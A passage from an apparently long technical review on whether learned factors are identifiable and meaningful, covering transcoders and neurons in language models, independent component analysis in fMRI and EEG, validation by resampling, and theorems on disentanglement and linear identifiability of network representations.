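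Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested naming more directly. A transcoder is a small network that imitates a layer by using a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The layers they studied are gated, like those in most current language models. A gated neuron resembles a bilinear neuron, except that one of its two readings first passes through a nonlinear function. When the neuron is highly active, it behaves almost like a product of the two readings. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two features, one for the sum of its two input vectors and one for their difference, which is the split into squares with s = 1.

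Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easily the examples that activate one unit can be distinguished from those that activate others. On the examples that activated them most strongly, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. On examples from the whole range of activity, neurons did noticeably worse. So a label such as "fires on dates" may be right for a neuron's strongest responses and wrong for many of its weaker ones. A CP decomposition doesn't separate strong from weak responses, because each factor stands for the neuron's behaviour on every input. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't ask people to judge the neurons.

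They also found that many transcoder features closely matched a single neuron in both input and output direction. In the later layers of 13 transcoders, these features typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. In one layer, they were active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched. This suggests that they kept the neurons' directions but responded to only some of the inputs that activate those neurons, which may be why transcoder features do better over the whole range.

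Some nameable features did not match any single neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, and none of them was specifically about red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons were more clearly about red. The transcoder also had features for particular two-word phrases. The best dictionary feature for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski were unsure whether the network itself represents these extra features. When they compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in the input, almost all the agreement came from the features that matched neurons.

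A group of neurons may also be easier to name than its members. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to search Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. They tested each group by removing it, and by keeping it while removing almost all other neurons in the same layers. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed these tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. On the remaining prompts, the computation may not depend on small groups, or the search may have missed them. Shilov and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tigges and colleagues, in which short descriptions predicted the strong activations of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

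One of the groups makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons, each in a different layer. Its description is unusually precise, since 99.7% of the prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an". Removing all six neurons greatly changed the model's predictions, but removing any one had almost no effect. Even an exact and unique decomposition of a single layer could return only one of these neurons.

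## Whether independent components match facts known by other means

Anyone with a network's weights can compare a layer's factors with its neurons, but brain researchers usually have no separate recordings of the signals they want to recover. Each electrode on a person's scalp records a weighted sum of signals from many parts of the brain. Since the 1990s, many researchers have used independent component analysis (ICA) to undo this mixing. ICA has a unique solution only under assumptions that the brain may not satisfy, so they have had to look for other evidence of what the components are.

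### How independence determines the axes

ICA assumes that

x = As,

where x holds the measurements at one moment, s holds the values of the hidden sources, and A is a fixed matrix of mixing weights. On its own, this model has the rotation problem. The assumptions that remove it are the ones given earlier: the sources are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others, and at most one of them follows a normal distribution, also called Gaussian. If A is also square and invertible, the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, describes the use of non-Gaussian sources as the main breakthrough in the theory.

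Suppose two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Most programs first "whiten" the measurements, transforming them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of one. They then only need to find a rotation or reflection. The whitened data here lie on the four corners of a square. On the true axes, the corners are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). On axes turned by 45 degrees, they are (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). As with the filled square described earlier, the turned coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent.

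A program can find the true axes by measuring how far each coordinate is from a normal distribution. One measure is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one, it is the average of y⁴, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution, positive for most distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails, and negative for flat ones. On a true axis, y⁴ is always 1, so the excess kurtosis is −2. On an axis turned by 45 degrees, y is 0 half of the time and ±√2 the other half, so y⁴ averages 2 and the excess kurtosis is −1. At any angle θ it is −2 + sin²(2θ), which is lowest only on the true axes.

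If both sources are normal, the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle, so it cannot identify the axes. A single normal source is not a problem, because once the program has found the others, only one perpendicular direction is left.

The CP decomposition solves the rotation problem in a similar way. Many sets of axes can rebuild the covariance matrix of x. The fourth-order statistics behind kurtosis form a table with four indices, which is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each source. Each term's weight is the excess kurtosis of its source, so the terms for normal sources are zero.

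However, some non-normal distributions also have zero excess kurtosis. The theorem covers sources with these distributions, but a program that relies on kurtosis cannot find them.

### What a program returns when the sources are dependent

An ICA program returns components whether or not the data contain independent sources. Suppose the two ±1 sources, s1 and s2, agree three quarters of the time instead of half. The excess kurtosis along each of them is still −2, the lowest possible value. But after whitening, their directions are 60 degrees apart, and most programs require perpendicular directions. A program that looks for one component at a time might find s1 exactly, but it would then have to return (2s2 − s1)/√3, a mixture of the two sources, as the second component. From another starting point, it might return s2 and (2s1 − s2)/√3.

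Hyvärinen explains why this problem is general. Two variables are independent only if every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. This imposes infinitely many conditions, but a matrix has only finitely many entries with which to meet them. He considers it "quite idealistic" to assume that real data are sums of strictly independent sources. He thinks that researchers should ask whether the assumption leads to meaningful components in a particular data set, and that ICA often tolerates some dependence.

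### A dispute about brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels. The usual form of ICA for fMRI treats the data as a sum of maps, each with its own time course, and looks for maps that are independent across voxels. Knowing whether a voxel is active in one map should not help predict whether it is active in another.

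Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, saw no physical reason why the brain's activity maps should be statistically independent. They wanted to know why the two most widely used ICA algorithms, InfoMax and FastICA, seemed to work anyway.

The researchers began with existing brain scans of people who looked at eight categories of images, such as faces, houses and shoes. The activity patterns for these categories overlap heavily, so they are not independent. When the researchers ran ICA on the scans for each category separately, the maps identified which category a person was viewing with an accuracy of 89% for InfoMax and 82% for FastICA, compared with 96% for the original analysis, which used the timing of the images. But when ICA received scans that included all eight categories, it returned a single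 component for looking at images in general.

Next, they made two artificial maps of 100×100 pixels, each with a rectangle of active pixels on a weaker background, and slid one rectangle across the image to change the overlap. The maps are independent when the share of the first rectangle inside the second equals the share of the image that the second covers. For example, rectangles of 1,500 and 2,000 pixels must overlap in 300 pixels, because 300/1,500 and 2,000/10,000 are both 0.2.

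At this size, both algorithms failed on one pair of independent maps, leaving a trace of each rectangle in the other map. They succeeded when the researchers moved the same rectangles apart, which made the maps dependent. With small rectangles, covering 4% and 5% of the image, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that the algorithms select for sparse maps, in which only a few voxels are active.

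Sparsity and independence are hard to tell apart because sparse maps are almost independent wherever their active regions lie. For the small rectangles, independence requires an overlap of only 20 pixels, so rectangles that don't overlap are still almost independent. For rectangles that cover about half the image, the required overlap is 2,400 pixels.

The researchers therefore also ran an fMRI experiment that separately varied how independent the activity maps were and how much of the analysed region was active. Three people watched two flashing wedges, each covering a third of a disk. When the wedges shared a third of their area, their activity maps should have been independent within the part of the brain that responds to the disk, but the algorithms did not do noticeably better than with other overlaps. They did better in most cases when the researchers enlarged the analysed region to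 the whole brain, which made the active share smaller.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the artificial maps had distributions of the wrong shape for these algorithms. In their standard versions, both algorithms work best on values with a single peak and heavy tails. Daubechies and colleagues had matched the active pixels to this shape, but an ICA source is the whole map, including the background. For the medium and large rectangles, the whole map's values have two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero.

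To test this explanation, Calhoun and colleagues drew independent sources with the same distributions, mixed them with random matrices and ran four algorithms. They also added a very large rectangle that left only a little background. The table gives the average error, which is 0 for perfect separation, and they counted errors below 0.1 as good.

| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | InfoMax for peaked sources (standard) | InfoMax for flat sources | Algorithm that adapts to the distribution |
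|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The adaptive algorithm separated the sources at every size, as expected from the theorem. The last row, which Calhoun and colleagues emphasised, is weaker evidence against sparsity than it seems. The standard algorithms did best there although nearly every pixel was active. But ICA programs usually subtract the average first, and relative to that average, a map with a small patch of background is just as sparse as one with a small patch of activity. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that a map's sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. The row for large rectangles is better evidence, because those maps have neither a small patch of activity nor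 a small patch of background, and two of the algorithms still separated them.

They also corrected an example from Daubechies and colleagues, who thought the sources were normal and that ICA had separated them because they were sparse. Each source was drawn sometimes from a wide normal distribution and sometimes from one a tenth as wide. This mixture is not normal and has an excess kurtosis of about 3, so ICA should be able to separate the sources.

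The two papers agree more about how the algorithms work than their titles suggest. Daubechies and colleagues also tried an algorithm that learns the distributions, and it too separated the independent medium rectangles. The standard algorithms therefore assume a particular shape of distribution as well as independence, and sparse maps usually have that shape. Daubechies and colleagues also showed that, for one heavy-tailed distribution, searching for the most probable components is equivalent to fitting the data with a penalty on the sum of absolute values, a common way to obtain sparse solutions.

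Both papers also say that ICA can separate some dependent sources, which Calhoun and colleagues describe as already widely known. So a convincing map is not evidence that the brain's sources are independent. Calhoun and colleagues did not repeat the wedge experiment, but their argument may explain its result, because adding inactive voxels changes a map's distribution as well as its sparsity.

The two groups disagreed about how well adaptive algorithms work on real scans. Daubechies and colleagues said theirs did not perform well. Calhoun and colleagues objected that Daubechies's group had given no evidence for this, and cited later studies in which such algorithms did better than the standard ones. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation*, still consider strict independence a limitation because it can wrongly rule out overlapping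 brain networks. They conclude that no version of ICA is best for all data.

### A physical check on scalp recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, allows a test that does not depend on whether the sources are independent. When the cells in a small patch of the brain's surface are active together, they produce nearly the same scalp voltages as a single current dipole, a tiny source of current with a position and a direction. An ICA component of EEG data consists of a time course and a scalp map, which gives the component's strength at each electrode. If a component comes from one such patch, its map should fit a dipole.

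Delorme, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar*, applied 22 algorithms to 13 EEG data sets, each with 71 channels, from people doing a visual memory task. They measured how much each algorithm reduced mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only for independent signals. They also counted the components whose scalp maps differed from the best-fitting dipole by less than 10% of the map's variance.

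AMICA reduced mutual information the most, by 43.1 kilobits per second, and 48.6% of its components fitted a dipole. FastICA reduced it by 42.7, and 35.5% of its components fitted. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduced it by 41.9, and only 4.4% fitted. Across 18 of the algorithms, the reduction in mutual information accounted for 96% of the variance in the share of components that fitted a dipole under a stricter limit of 5%. The relation also held within 12 of the 13 data sets, but it was weaker, accounting for an average of 64% of the variance.

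This is strong evidence because the algorithms used no information about the positions of the electrodes or how currents spread through the head. If someone shuffled the electrodes' labels, ICA would return the same time courses, with the entries of each map shuffled in the same way, so nothing in the method favors maps that look like dipoles. The test is also sensitive to the choice of axes, because a rotation that mixes two sources also mixes their scalp maps, and the sum of two dipoles in different places does not usually fit a single dipole. The test can therefore detect a distortion that would recur in every repetition of the study.

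Sphering, one of the other algorithms, shows how such a check can fail. It whitens the data while keeping each component close to one electrode, and 87% of its components fitted a dipole, far more than for AMICA. But each map peaks at a single electrode by construction, so it resembles a dipole just below that electrode regardless of brain activity. Delorme and colleagues left sphering out of the later comparisons because its time courses did not correlate well with those from the ICA algorithms.

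The 18 algorithms also seem to exclude three that reduced mutual information even less than PCA did. Between 27% and 40% of the components from those three fitted a dipole, so the relation does not hold for every algorithm. About half of AMICA's components did not fit a dipole. These could be mixtures or real sources spread over a larger area. A good fit also does not prove that a component comes from one patch of the brain, because eye movements and scalp muscles can produce dipole-like maps. Delorme and colleagues note that other arrangements of sources might fit as well.

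In fMRI, researchers can make a similar check by measuring how fast the signal decays after each scanner pulse. Changes in blood oxygen alter the rate of decay, while many artefacts alter the signal's initial strength. *Impact of multi-echo ICA modeling decisions on motor-task fMRI analysis* rejects a component if, for example, more voxels fit the artefact pattern than the blood-oxygen pattern. This helps separate blood-oxygen signals from artefacts, but it does not show whether a component corresponds to one brain network or a mixture of several.

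### Repeating the analysis

Most data sets offer no such physical check. Hyvärinen complained that scientists often publish independent components "without any kind of validation", which he thought violated the basic principles of scientific publication. He did not recommend testing whether the components are independent, because ICA can often find the right ones even when they are far from independent. He distinguished two other questions. One is whether the algorithm found the best solution or got stuck at a poor one. The other is whether the components could have come from noise.

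A tool called ICASSO helps to answer both. It runs ICA many times, from different starting points or on resampled data, and groups similar components from different runs into clusters. A cluster's stability index is the average absolute correlation between its members minus their average absolute correlation with components outside it. If these averages are 0.95 and 0.10, the index is 0.85. The maximum is 1.

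In *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, Wei, Bao and Fan (2022) used ICASSO to run four algorithms 10 to 100 times on scans from two people. InfoMax's most reliable results had a median index of 0.98 for one person and nearly 1 for the other, and each cluster contained exactly one component from every run. FastICA reached 0.95 and 0.99, but some of its clusters were missing a component from some runs or contained extra ones. Wei and colleagues varied only the starting points, so their results are evidence about the algorithms, not the brain.

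Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, describe a test that runs ICA separately on data from different people, or from different sessions with the same person, and checks whether any components are more alike than chance would produce. They defined chance as the similarity that would remain if ICA had returned a random rotation of each person's whitened data and the people had no brain patterns in common. They estimated this similarity from the data because brain maps are smooth, and two unrelated smooth maps can look alike.

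They applied the test to resting scans from ten people, with 48 components for each person. Between 28% and 36% of the components matched components from other people, depending on how strict the test was and how it grouped components into clusters. Some clusters corresponded to known networks, such as areas for movement and hearing. The unmatched components could be noise or reflect real differences between people, but some may be pieces of networks that ICA split differently in each person.

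The number of components matters here too. With 75 components per person, 49% matched. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar cite earlier work in which the default-mode network, a group of areas active at rest, appeared as one component when researchers asked for 10 and as up to four when they asked for 50.

Components can also recur without coming from brain activity. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar point out that artefacts sometimes form consistent clusters, and that their test does not favour brain activity over artefacts. Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, ran ICASSO on scans from 1,084 people after an automatic program had removed artefacts. When they extracted many components, some still reflected signals from white matter or from the fluid around the brain. They identified these components by comparing them with anatomical maps of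 white matter and the fluid, which ICA had not used.

### Sorting components into brain signal and artefact

Because ICA separates sources of any kind, researchers usually have to sort its components before they can study the brain. *Hand classification of fMRI ICA noise components* (Griffanti, Douaud and colleagues, 2017) gives rules for doing this by eye. A component that reflects brain activity should have a few large clusters of voxels, mostly in grey matter, and a time course that changes slowly and fairly regularly. A ring around the edge of the brain suggests that the person moved, and stripes in alternate slices suggest a problem with the scanner. Griffanti and colleagues advise keeping a component unless it is clearly an artefact.

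In two brain-imaging studies, about a third of the components failed these tests. In *Effects of Maternal Fish Oil and/or 5-Methyl-Tetrahydrofolate Supplementation during Pregnancy*, a study of ten-year-olds, researchers discarded 14 of 40 components because they were known types of artefact or lay mainly outside grey matter. In *Electrophysiological Correlation Patterns of Resting State Networks in Single Subjects*, 9 of 30 components reflected white matter, movement, breathing or similar causes. These proportions depend on the scans, the cleaning steps and the number of components, so they are not general rates.

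Most of these components were not failures of ICA. Breathing and head movement change the measurements, so a component that isolates one of them matches a generating factor and is easy to name. But brain researchers aren't interested in those factors, so a unique component can be real and still be irrelevant to them.

Sorting the components depends on human judgment. *Physiological Noise in Brainstem fMRI* describes manual classification as subjective and dependent on the rater's experience. In *A manually denoised audio-visual movie watching fMRI dataset for the studyforrest project*, two experts agreed on each label. They needed a category called "unknown signal" for components that looked neither like typical brain activity nor clearly like an artefact, and another for artefacts with no clear source. Automatic sorting also depends on human judgment, because researchers train and test the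 programs on human labels. *The relationship between spatial configuration and functional connectivity of brain regions* reports that one such program, ICA-FIX, matched trained raters' labels for 99% of signal components and 99% of artefact components in a large data set. However, its output still contained artefacts when Wylie and colleagues asked for many components.

### Which checks have a counterpart for network features

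Researchers can apply resampling directly to neural networks by retraining a sparse autoencoder from another starting point or on other data and comparing the features. Instead of comparing people, they can compare separately trained networks, as Nelson and colleagues did with their two image classifiers. To ask the equivalent of Hyvärinen's question about noise, they can decompose a network with random weights. A way of judging features has to distinguish trained networks from random ones, and automated scores of written descriptions may not, since Joshi and colleagues report that these scores can be high even for random structure.

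Sorting features by eye is harder in a neural network than in fMRI data. A person who labels fMRI components knows where grey matter is, how fast blood flow changes and what faults a scanner produces. Nobody has an anatomical map of a language model made before its features were found, so people labelling those features usually have to rely on the inputs that activate them.

The dipole test needs a fact that the decomposition did not use, and when a method learns features only from activations, the network's weights can supply one. The transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied learned to imitate a layer from its inputs and outputs, yet many of their features closely matched the input and output directions of a single neuron. This is good evidence that those features correspond to the layer's own parts. But a neuron can be polysemantic, so matching one does not show that a feature has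 a single meaning, just as a dipole fit does not show what a patch of the brain does.

A researcher can also test a network's feature by removing it, running the same input again and comparing the two outputs. Delorme and colleagues could not do this with EEG, because they could not switch off one source in a person's brain and record the same moment again.

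## Whether meaningful factors can be identified without labels

A factor can be unique but mean nothing to people, and people may care about a factor that no analysis of the data could single out.

Data cannot separate traits that always change together. If every dog in a set of pet photographs is indoors and every cat is outdoors, a component that is high for the dogs and low for the cats could represent either the animal or the place. A few photographs of dogs outdoors would separate the two.

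Sometimes a law of nature ties two traits together. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe an electrical circuit in which the resistance R depends only on the temperature T:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)),

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a property of the material. Sensors attached to this circuit never record one quantity moving without the other. A component that tracks temperature therefore tracks resistance just as well. The two differ only in scale and starting point, which identifiability theorems usually treat as harmless, but they mean different things to an engineer, who could change the resistance without changing the temperature by installing a resistor made of another material.

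Even when positions in a plane vary widely, they have no natural axes. Sailors use north and east, while people in Manhattan use a street grid turned about 29 degrees from north. If a data set shows dots in a round, normally distributed cloud, independent component analysis (ICA) cannot choose between pairs of perpendicular axes. If the dots fill a square, ICA returns axes parallel to its sides, but these only reflect which positions the designer of the data included. A method can still recover position as a single two-dimensional factor when it cannot recover either coordinate.

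### Why independence does not determine the factors

Machine learning researchers hoped to recover generating factors such as position, size and colour from unlabelled images. They call a representation disentangled if each of its coordinates depends on at most one factor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2019) proved that no method can learn such a representation from arbitrary unlabelled data without further assumptions.

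"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that for any two or more independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. If the world produces images as x = h(z), the same images can be written as x = h(f⁻¹(ẑ)), where ẑ = f(z). The factors are independent in both descriptions, and both give the same distribution of images, so a method that sees only the images can't tell which description is true. A representation that is disentangled for z is entangled for ẑ.

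The normal distribution gives the simplest case. Let z₁ be the size of a disc and z₂ its brightness, both measured from their averages, and suppose they are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Then

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent and standard normal. In one account, the images vary in size and brightness. In the other, u makes discs larger and brighter, and v makes them larger and dimmer.

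For other distributions, the proof converts each factor into a normal one, mixes the results, and converts back. Suppose both factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an image has the values 0.9 and 0.5. The points on a standard normal distribution with 90% and 50% of the probability below them are 1.28 and 0. Mixing them with the formulas for u and v gives 0.91 for both. About 82% of the normal distribution lies below 0.91, so both new values are 0.82. An image with the values 0.5 and 0.5 keeps them, so lowering only the first factor from 0.9 to 0.5 changes both new values from 0.82 to 0.5.

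Linear ICA can find the axes of independent, uniformly distributed factors because it allows only linear maps. Two such factors can also be converted to a normal distribution, rotated and converted back, which gives new factors that are still independent and uniform. Linear ICA excludes this map because it bends the square of possible values. If images can be any smooth function of the factors, independence rules out very few sets of factors.

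The same data can be split into independent components in more than one way. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this idea to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. For example, we can replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly at every height, so it is independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. We could equally start with weight and take the percentile of height among people of the same weight, or start with any mixture of the two. Each choice gives a pair of independent components, and the pairs have different meanings.

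*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that collecting more data would not help, because the rival solutions fit even infinitely many images equally well. But the theorem does not rule out finding the true factors in a particular dataset. Locatello and colleagues conclude that this requires assumptions about both the method and the data. The method has to prefer some solutions to others, and those preferred solutions have to be the true ones for the data.

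### What happened when researchers tried

In 2019, most methods for disentanglement were versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them, while a penalty pushes the numbers towards independent normal distributions. Locatello and colleagues compared six versions on seven image data sets whose generating factors were known. For each method and data set, they tried six penalty strengths with 50 random starting points each. They scored all of the more than 12,000 resulting models on six published measures of disentanglement.

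On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, and no method was consistently best.

Someone without labels would therefore need another way to recognise a good run. The researchers found no clear link between disentanglement and quantities that can be computed without labels, such as reconstruction error. They also tested whether good settings carry over to other data sets and measures. Settings chosen on the same data set with the same measure did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of comparisons. This fell to 59.3% when the settings came from another data set, and to 54.9% when the measure also differed.

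One reason for the poor results may be that the penalties acted on codes that researchers don't use as the representation. For each image, a VAE produces an average code and a spread, and training uses random codes drawn around the average. The penalties mostly made the coordinates of these random codes uncorrelated. Researchers use the average codes instead, and in all but one of the methods examined for this, the coordinates of the average codes generally became more dependent as the penalty grew.

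Five of the six measures agreed with one another, strongly on some data sets and mildly on others, but the sixth, Modularity, did not. Agreement between measures is weak evidence that they are right. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested popular measures on artificial representations with known properties, and each measure failed in some setting. DCI Disentanglement, which Locatello's group had also used, gave a perfect score to a representation that had lost nine of ten factors. Another measure pairs each learned coordinate with the factor it correlates with. It reached 0.97 out of 1 for a representation that mixed the factors, because the factors were strongly correlated. Random coordinates can also raise this score by chance. With m random coordinates and n samples, it is roughly √(2 ln m / n), or about 0.43 for 10,000 coordinates and 100 samples.

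Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations make later learning easier. They trained classifiers to predict the generating factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers warned against reading too much into this because few of their models were well disentangled.

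These results cover methods from 2017 and 2018. More recently, Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders, which have no independence penalty, and then applied linear ICA to their codes. Across four data sets, ICA raised the average score for how well each coordinate tracks a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65. The best of three specialised methods averaged 0.59, although all three beat the plain autoencoder with ICA on photographs of a real robot arm. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because Nelson's group assumes that the process behind the images roughly preserves distances, which rules out most of the nonlinear alternatives. But the comparison used labels to select the best version of each model, so it shows what the method can achieve but not how to recognise a good run without labels.

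Nelson and colleagues then tried whitening and ICA on data whose true factors nobody knows. They took a network trained on microscope images of cells and used its activations to predict whether researchers had altered a particular gene, in batches of cells that the classifier had not seen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score for the gene MTOR was 0.663 with the original activations, 0.690 after whitening, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. A random rotation of the whitened activations gave 0.679. ICA also scored highest for the other five genes. The classifiers split the data on one coordinate at a time, so this is good evidence that ICA's axes are more useful than arbitrary ones, though it doesn't show what any of them means.

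### Using time and circumstances

Researchers have restored uniqueness by restricting the process that generates the data, and also by using information about when or where each observation arose. Hyvärinen and colleagues review results of the second kind for nonlinear ICA, which assumes x = f(s), with independent sources s and an unknown invertible function f. In one version, the data fall into known segments, such as stretches of a recording, and the distributions of the sources change from one segment to the next. Any recorded variable that changes these distributions, such as the person or country an observation comes from, can take the place of the segment.

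A small example shows how this helps. Suppose two sources follow normal distributions with mean zero. Both have a variance of 1 in segment 0, and the variance of s₁ doubles in segment 1. Now compare how common a given observation x is in the two segments. The function f stretches and squeezes the data in the same way in both, so its effect cancels. The logarithm of the ratio is

log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) = s₁²/4 − ½ log 2.

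The comparison depends only on s₁, however complicated f is. A segment in which only the variance of s₂ doubles would isolate s₂ in the same way.

Usually several sources change at once, by unknown amounts. Each comparison then gives a weighted sum of s₁² and s₂². If the weights differ enough between segments, these sums determine the squares up to a linear map, which linear ICA can undo if the sources are also independent over the whole recording. But if both variances always change by the same factor, every comparison gives a multiple of s₁² + s₂², which can't distinguish the sources from a rotation of them. The requirement that the variances change by different factors is Cattell's principle of proportional change, applied to segments instead of studies.

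As with Cattell's tables, the model can also fail to fit the data when there are enough segments. With two sources, every comparison must be a weighted sum of the same two functions, plus a constant. Three segments give two comparisons, which can always supply these functions, but the comparison added by a fourth segment may not fit them.

In the example, the data still determine only the square of each source, so we can tell how far a source is from its average but not in which direction. If the source were temperature, a day 10 degrees above average would look the same as a day 10 degrees below.

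Dependence over time can help identify the sources without dividing the data into segments. If each source depends on its own past, independence imposes many more conditions, because s₁ now must also be independent of s₂ a moment ago. Darmois's percentiles satisfy the conditions for a single moment but generally not those for every delay. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 that the sources are identifiable, up to their order and an increasing or decreasing function of each, if they depend strongly enough on their past and are far enough from normal. This leaves less ambiguity than the squares do, because such a function either preserves or reverses the ranking of values. If a source were temperature, a person who knew which end of the scale was hot could tell which of two days was hotter.

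Both theorems require independent sources. If the hidden causes of a video influence one another, as traffic and weather probably do, the theorems don't guarantee that the recovered components are those causes.

### What predictions determine

Other theorems make no assumption about how the world produces the data. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) studied networks that turn an input x into a vector f(x) with M entries, assign a vector g(y) to each possible output y, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose outputs are possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

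For any two outputs a and b,

log(p(a|x)/p(b|x)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

If two networks give the same probabilities, they have the same log ratios, and therefore the same dot products between f(x) and the difference vectors. M pairs of outputs with linearly independent difference vectors give M linear equations, which determine f(x) once the difference vectors are known. Suppose M is 2 and the two log ratios are 2 and 1. If one network's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its f(x) is (2, 1). If another's are (1, 1) and (1, −1), its f(x) is (1.5, 0.5). The same matrix converts one network's f(x) into the other's for every input, so the representation is identifiable up to an invertible linear map.

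This is the same rotation problem as in M = ABᵀ, because the table of log ratios, with a row for each input and a column for each output, is the product of a table of input vectors and a table of output vectors. The theorem also shows that a deep network, however complicated, introduces no further ambiguity in its last representation. The theorem requires more outputs than dimensions, a condition that language models easily meet.

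If such a linear map relates two networks and a weighted sum of one network's coordinates indicates whether a text is in French, then some weighted sum of the other's coordinates does too. But the seventh coordinate may represent French in one network and not in the other. The theorem also doesn't link any direction to a cause in the world, so it establishes statistical identifiability but not structural identifiability.

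The representations of separately trained networks agree only partially. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the final representations were closer to linear functions of one another than those in earlier layers. In their smaller experiments, agreement rose with more data and larger networks. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-160M. After matching coordinates, the average mismatch was 21.9% of the width of the representation. The best linear map reduced it to 13.1%. ICA reduced it to 20.2% without using the correspondence between the copies.

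### When the fit is only approximate

The theorem about predictions assumes that two networks give exactly the same probabilities, but real networks only come close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that networks with close predictions can still have dissimilar representations. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, which is zero only if they are identical.

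One proof constructs two networks that give the highest probability to the same output for every input but arrange their output vectors differently around the origin. Lengthening these vectors raises the probability of that output in both networks, so their predictions converge, but it doesn't change their representations f(x). When the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence between their predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001, even after the best linear alignment.

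This happens because of the unlikely outputs. If both networks assign almost all the probability to "cat" for an image, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to "truck" and "ship" barely affects the divergence. Yet the proof of linear identifiability relies on such ratios to determine f(x).

A similar rearrangement can occur in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier more than once with two-dimensional representations. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The test losses were nearly equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between the runs' representations after alignment was only 0.55. Their predictions were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1, so this example doesn't show whether networks with nearly equal predictions can differ in this way. Practical networks also use far more than two dimensions,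 and in experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

The researchers also defined a stricter distance, which gives weight to the ratios between the probabilities of unlikely outputs, and proved that networks close by this measure have similar representations. But their trained image classifiers were too far apart for the proof to guarantee anything about their representations. Nelson and colleagues instead allow for layers that distort distances a little, but their theorems still assume infinite data and perfect training. Some exact theorems now have approximate versions, but none of these results guarantees that ordinary training, which stops when the loss is low enough, will give nearly unique factors.

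### Whether people can use the factors

Measures of disentanglement compare a representation with the generating factors without involving people. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed each participant an image, a target image and one control for each coordinate of the representation, usually a slider, which changed the image immediately. Participants were asked to adjust the controls until the image matched the target closely enough. The researchers expected people to succeed more often and finish faster if they understood what each control did.

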